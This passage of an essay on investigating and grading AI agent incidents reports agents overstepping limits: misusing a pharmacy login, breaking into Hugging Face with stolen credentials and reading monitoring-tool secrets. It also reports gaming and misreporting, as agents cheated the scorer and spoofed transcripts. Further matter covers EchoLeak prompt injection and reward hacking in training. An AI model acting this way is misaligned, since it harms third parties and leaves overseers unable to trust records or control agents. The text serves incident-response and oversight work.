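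In the pharmacy, the approval system treats a valid login as proof that a pharmacist is looking at the draft. That was reasonable when only people could log in, but then head office put an agent on the same network and nobody told the team that runs the approval system. One good repair is therefore to require a card that the pharmacist carries. This would work whatever made the agent use the login, so the investigator doesn't have to look inside the model.

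An investigator using the same method at OpenAI would look beyond the agents to the people watching them and the warning signs those people missed. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model, who may pause its work and who may approve a restart. These changes address how staff share information and who has the authority to act, and researchers would not have identified them by studying the model.

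There is little evidence on whether the replacements prevent more harm. The NHS framework is only a few years old. Published uses of CAST mostly reanalyse accidents that had already been investigated, and finding more contributing factors doesn't prove that fewer accidents will follow. Serious events are also too rare for a quick test. A hospital that averages four a year would have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance alone, so a drop to two in the first year of a new method is weak evidence that the method works. The case for the new methods therefore depends mostly on the known faults of the old one.

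### Four quicker methods

An AI company can learn a good deal about an incident in days, without a full analysis:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Account of each safeguard | Which ones failed and what to repair first | Whether the others share a weakness that this event didn't expose |
| Rerun with one condition changed | Whether that condition makes the behaviour more or less common | Why the model responds to it, or much about very rare behaviour |
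| Replay against stronger controls | Whether the new controls would have caught the recorded actions | What the agent would have done after a control stopped it |
| Search of old logs | Whether similar events happened before, and how widely | That nothing else happened, since a search can miss events |

The pharmacy engineer already has most of the first, because she needed it for the grade. She can answer Leveson's question by noting, next to each failed safeguard, why the chain had trusted it.

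A rerun comes closest to testing a cause. The vendor's agent used a planted login in three of fifty test runs. Suppose the vendor adds a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that only a pharmacist may approve a draft, and the agent then leaves the login alone in fifty more runs. This is weak evidence that the sentence helped. If it made no difference and three of the hundred runs were going to go wrong anyway, all three would fall in the first fifty about one time in eight. If the vendor instead ran each version 200 times and the agent misused the login in 12 runs, all before the change, that chance would be about one in 5,000. The vendor could then say with some confidence that the missing sentence was part of the cause, at least in the mock pharmacy.

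Investigators can easily change more than one condition by accident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show which of them matters. It also offers little reassurance about models in the laboratory, which researchers often run without either.

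Outsiders could not run the most direct experiment, a rerun with the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. According to Greenblatt, who helped investigate from outside, the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but a developer should also plan how investigators can run such a model under supervision. Otherwise, the precaution will prevent the developer from learning what happened.

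A replay takes fewer resources because nobody has to run the agent. According to National Law Review, the US agencies suggest replaying an incident before restarting, to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. OpenAI replayed recorded runs through its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried.

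But the behavior in a recording can't change in response to a new control. When OpenAI blocked one route to the internet in early July, its agents found another within days. A replay of the June recordings would have shown that the old route was closed, but it wouldn't have revealed the new one. A replay can therefore show that a new control is inadequate, but not that it is good enough.

Searching the logs is the quickest way to find out whether an incident is larger than it looks. The US agencies also advise operators to check whether similar agents were involved or have the same failed controls. The pharmacy chain can search the records of its other 299 shops for approvals that came from an agent's computer, which might take an afternoon.

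The count depends on what the search looks for. Greenblatt and his colleagues used a classifier to look for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts. A narrow definition gave at least 20%, and looser ones gave about 50%. A related search for actual tampering missed the agent that had founded the message board. A company can estimate how much its search misses by planting 20 known examples in its logs. If the search finds 16 of them, it catches about 80% of such events, so finding eight real events suggests that there were about ten.

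### Sorting the possible causes

These methods work better if the investigator has a list of causes to test. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, provide one, based partly on methods for investigating human error. They group the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The pharmacy examples below are guesses that the engineer could test:

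| Type | What it covers | Possible example | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Training rewarded finished prescriptions, however the agent got them approved | Change logs, training documents, access to the model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent found | It could open a folder with a login in it, or read a forged e-mail | Prompts, files it read, permissions, the state of each tool |
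| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | It took approval to be part of its task | Written reasoning, actions, timestamps |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for visible mistakes, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. In their account, these mistakes are closest to the incident but arise from the other two types of factor. The vendor could change the training or the chain could move the login, and either change might be enough. An investigator required to name a single root cause would have to ignore one of these fixes.

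Sometimes even the developer can't name a root cause. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

The framework's main worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an e-mail could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's software had failed to filter the e-mail, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would have needed the model's logs and written reasoning to determine that.

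This example shows that investigators can use the framework to decide which records to request, but not that two investigators with those records would agree on the causes. A grader could have assigned a severity grade without the missing answer, because either way the filter failed and the same data was at risk.

The records needed for an investigation may be gone by the time it starts. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if someone opens an investigation or the agent does risky work. Under some business contracts, however, the developer stores nothing by default. A pharmacy chain with such a contract would gain privacy but could hardly investigate an incident, so it should keep its own copy of what the agent read and did.

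### The case for a full analysis

Official documents still call for an explanation. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, said reports should include a root-cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". The US agencies ask for an after-action report and, in voluntary reports to the government, an explanation of what the agent did without permission. METR goes further and, according to The Decoder, wants investigators of the most serious incidents to work out which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

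The best argument for a full root-cause analysis is that quick methods mostly lead to repairs to the systems around the model. If training taught the model to misbehave, the same training may have taught its successors to do so too, and a better network restriction won't change that. The Hugging Face investigations, which OpenAI and the outside investigators published in August 2026, give some idea of what a longer investigation can add.

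They found that many of the agents had been given tasks they couldn't complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking exercises, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and the agents that used the most reasoning were the most likely to find the board. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by giving agents the same amount of reasoning on tasks it knows they can solve.

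The motive turned out to be getting past the automatic scorer rather than theft. According to Greenblatt, the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they went looking for details of the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

The investigators explained the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. Greenblatt and his colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. The investigators had access to much of the same evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, and still disagreed about emphasis, so waiting for them to agree would delay the grade for a long time.

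OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original and was rewarded for doing so. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment at a rising rate, and the rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose.

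This is plausible evidence that training reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI words the claim cautiously. To confirm it, the company would have to train a similar model without the flawed tasks and compare the two, which would be very expensive. The outside investigators couldn't check the explanation because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded whether the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

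Finally, the investigators found that some agents had tampered with transcripts, using a tool they had built to show one command while the computer ran another. One transcript shows an instruction to print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Greenblatt and his colleagues found clear signs of this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those graders and monitors read a different record.

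### Would the findings have changed the grade?

On the illustrative table for agent incidents, the breach was already level 4 on 20 July, so no finding could have raised the grade. Findings about likelihood and motive aren't reasons to lower it either. OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but being unlikely doesn't make the break-in less severe. The agents' odd motive doesn't make it less severe either, because stolen credentials are equally useful to whoever finds them next.

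The findings would have mattered much more on 27 June, when the responders learned of the message board and would probably have graded the incident level 3. They knew which service the agents were using, so they could have searched its older records and found the earlier events in OpenAI's timeline. The first message dated from 12 May and came from a training run, not a hacking test. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the same service, and agents in a separate research run used other people's exposed credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

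These facts would have justified level 4. The behaviour had spread beyond one test, and agents had already acted on a platform that many organisations depend on, so a grave outcome had become easy to imagine. Stopping only the hacking tests would have let the training runs continue.

A later finding affects one of the safeguards that worked. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to the agents. Less than three hours later, according to the company's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool, but a grader who had counted its alerts as an independent safeguard would have had to stop counting them until the credentials were replaced.

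### The cost of a low first grade

A well-known revision of a severity grade followed the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, the regulator provisionally rated the accident level 4 on the international scale. On 18 March it raised the rating to level 5 for each of three reactors. On 12 April it combined the three ratings into one for a single event, at level 7, which until then only Chernobyl had received.

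Most of the radioactive release had taken place in March, and by 12 April the authorities had better estimates of its size. The regulator's own estimate was several times the threshold for level 7. The rating rose because people had measured the effects and had stopped grading each reactor separately, not because the accident had become much worse since March. The new rating didn't depend on an explanation of why the plant's defences had failed, which investigators spent years working out.

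The low rating doesn't seem to have delayed the first evacuations. The government ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave by the evening of 12 March. The main harm was to public trust. France's nuclear safety authority had said in mid-March that the accident was at least level 6. When Japan raised its rating to level 7 a month later, some people thought the plant had suffered a new disaster, and others thought officials had hidden the truth. A low first grade would do more direct damage at an AI company that uses grades to decide what to switch off, because the dangerous system would keep running.

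Nobody could measure the release on the first day, so it would be unfair to expect the regulator to have given the right level then. But it could have published a range, such as "at least level 4, possibly level 7". A range makes a later increase less of a shock and helps people know what to prepare for. The pharmacy engineer can do the same by writing "level 3, possibly 4" on her form.

### When to change a grade

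A severity grade depends on the credible worst outcome and the remaining safeguards, so a finding should change the grade only if it changes one of those. Most of the rules follow from this:

| New finding | What the grader should do |
|---|---|
| Safeguards share a weakness | Count them as one, or as none if the weakness has already let the event past |
| It happened again after a repair | Stop counting the repair, and grade the events together |
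| It reached more systems or people | Restate the credible worst outcome |
| The agent hid its actions or altered records | Stop counting any monitor that relied on those records |
| Somebody has attacked a safeguard on the same version, and it held | Count it, and lower the grade if the table allows |

Suppose the pharmacy engineer learns on Monday, as she could from a list of permissions, that the login the agent used can also change the robot's dose limits. The approval and the dose limit then share a weakness, because the agent could have raised the limit before sending the draft. No safeguard is left to count, so the grade rises from 3 to 4. The pharmacy chain has to stop the dispensing robots until it removes that permission from the login.

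A severity grade leaves out likelihood, so two identical level 1 events don't add up to a level 2. A second event matters to the grade only if it got past the repair that followed the first, or if the two turn out to be parts of something larger. Otherwise, recurrence should raise the priority of the repair but not the grade.

Concealment can justify a higher grade because it makes the record less reliable, which is a better reason than the bad intent it suggests. If an agent can alter the record, a clean record no longer shows that nothing else happened, and the grader may have relied on it when she decided how far the event had spread. She should raise the grade if the event could have been worse than the surviving evidence suggests, and check a copy of the logs that the agent couldn't reach.

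Lowering a grade should require evidence at least as good as a test on the current version of the system. Several common arguments don't meet this standard. A week without a recurrence may only mean that the behaviour is rare, a convincing explanation may be wrong, and a fault that an engineer says she has fixed may still be there. The US agencies' list of checks before a restart, as National Law Review summarises it, is a useful model. It includes testing that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown controls all work.

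This makes it easier to raise a grade than to lower one, so grades will probably drift upwards a little. Each false alarm means some days of lost work, which a company can limit by doing the tests quickly. Lowering a grade by mistake restarts a dangerous system when people are no longer watching it. For level 1 and level 2 incidents, where the stakes are smaller, a company could reasonably let the grader lower the grade on her own judgement.

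A successful repair makes the system safer but does not make the past incident less serious. The form should therefore record both the highest grade the incident reached and its current grade, which determines what stays switched off. Otherwise, a company that repairs its systems quickly would end the year with only minor incidents on record.

Each revision should also carry a date, the name of the person who made it, and the fact that prompted it. The record should show whether each cause has been confirmed. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI failures that labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". These labels let someone reading the record six months later tell which explanations were tested and which were guesses.

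### Who should grade

The engineer on call has to assign the first grade, because nobody else is available. She often works for the team whose project she may have to stop. She knows that a level 3 will delay a launch or close 300 services, and that her colleagues will ask whether it was necessary. Because those consequences are certain and immediate, while the harm from a low grade may never happen, even an honest engineer can grade too low without noticing.

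Fukushima's regulator was in a comparable position because it belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with a more independent body in 2012. We can't tell how much this conflict affected the early ratings, because the regulator also lacked measurements. But people will trust even an honest grade less if they have to wonder about the grader's motive.

A company can remove some of this pressure with rules. Anyone may raise a grade, but only someone outside the affected team may lower it. When an incident is graded level 2 or above, a second person who hasn't seen the first grade should also grade it within a day or so. If the two grades differ, the higher one should apply until the graders agree. Security staff can have the opposite bias, since frightening incidents help justify their budgets, so the two graders should come from different parts of the company.

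The most serious incidents should have an outside reviewer. GovAI wants the law to require this, and points out that the EU's reporting regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face investigation shows the value and limits of a voluntary review. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and read transcripts that the company said were unredacted. OpenAI originally gave them two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them another set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their report substantially as a result. An outside reviewer should be able to choose the sample from the start, because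 a company can influence the result by selecting the transcripts, even if it answers every question honestly.

The investigators also agreed on the questions and dates with OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from the published report. They say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they admit this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. A legal right to investigate would reduce that pressure, because the investigator's next job wouldn't depend on an invitation.

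Outside reviewers need independent tools as well. Greenblatt and his colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that the model had misled them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a better choice, at least for a second reading.

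Lawyers can make independence harder to achieve. National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal privilege, which can keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. That protects the company but can keep the findings from people who need them. The US agencies' practices don't mention privilege. A company could keep the legal advice confidential and still give the reviewer the logs, the grade and the reasons for it.

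Most reviews look at incidents a company has already called serious, so they miss the ones it graded too low. An outside reviewer should also regrade a random sample of level 1 incidents each year. If one in ten deserved a higher grade, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a pharmacy chain, this would take perhaps two days, and it would make assigning level 1 for convenience much riskier.
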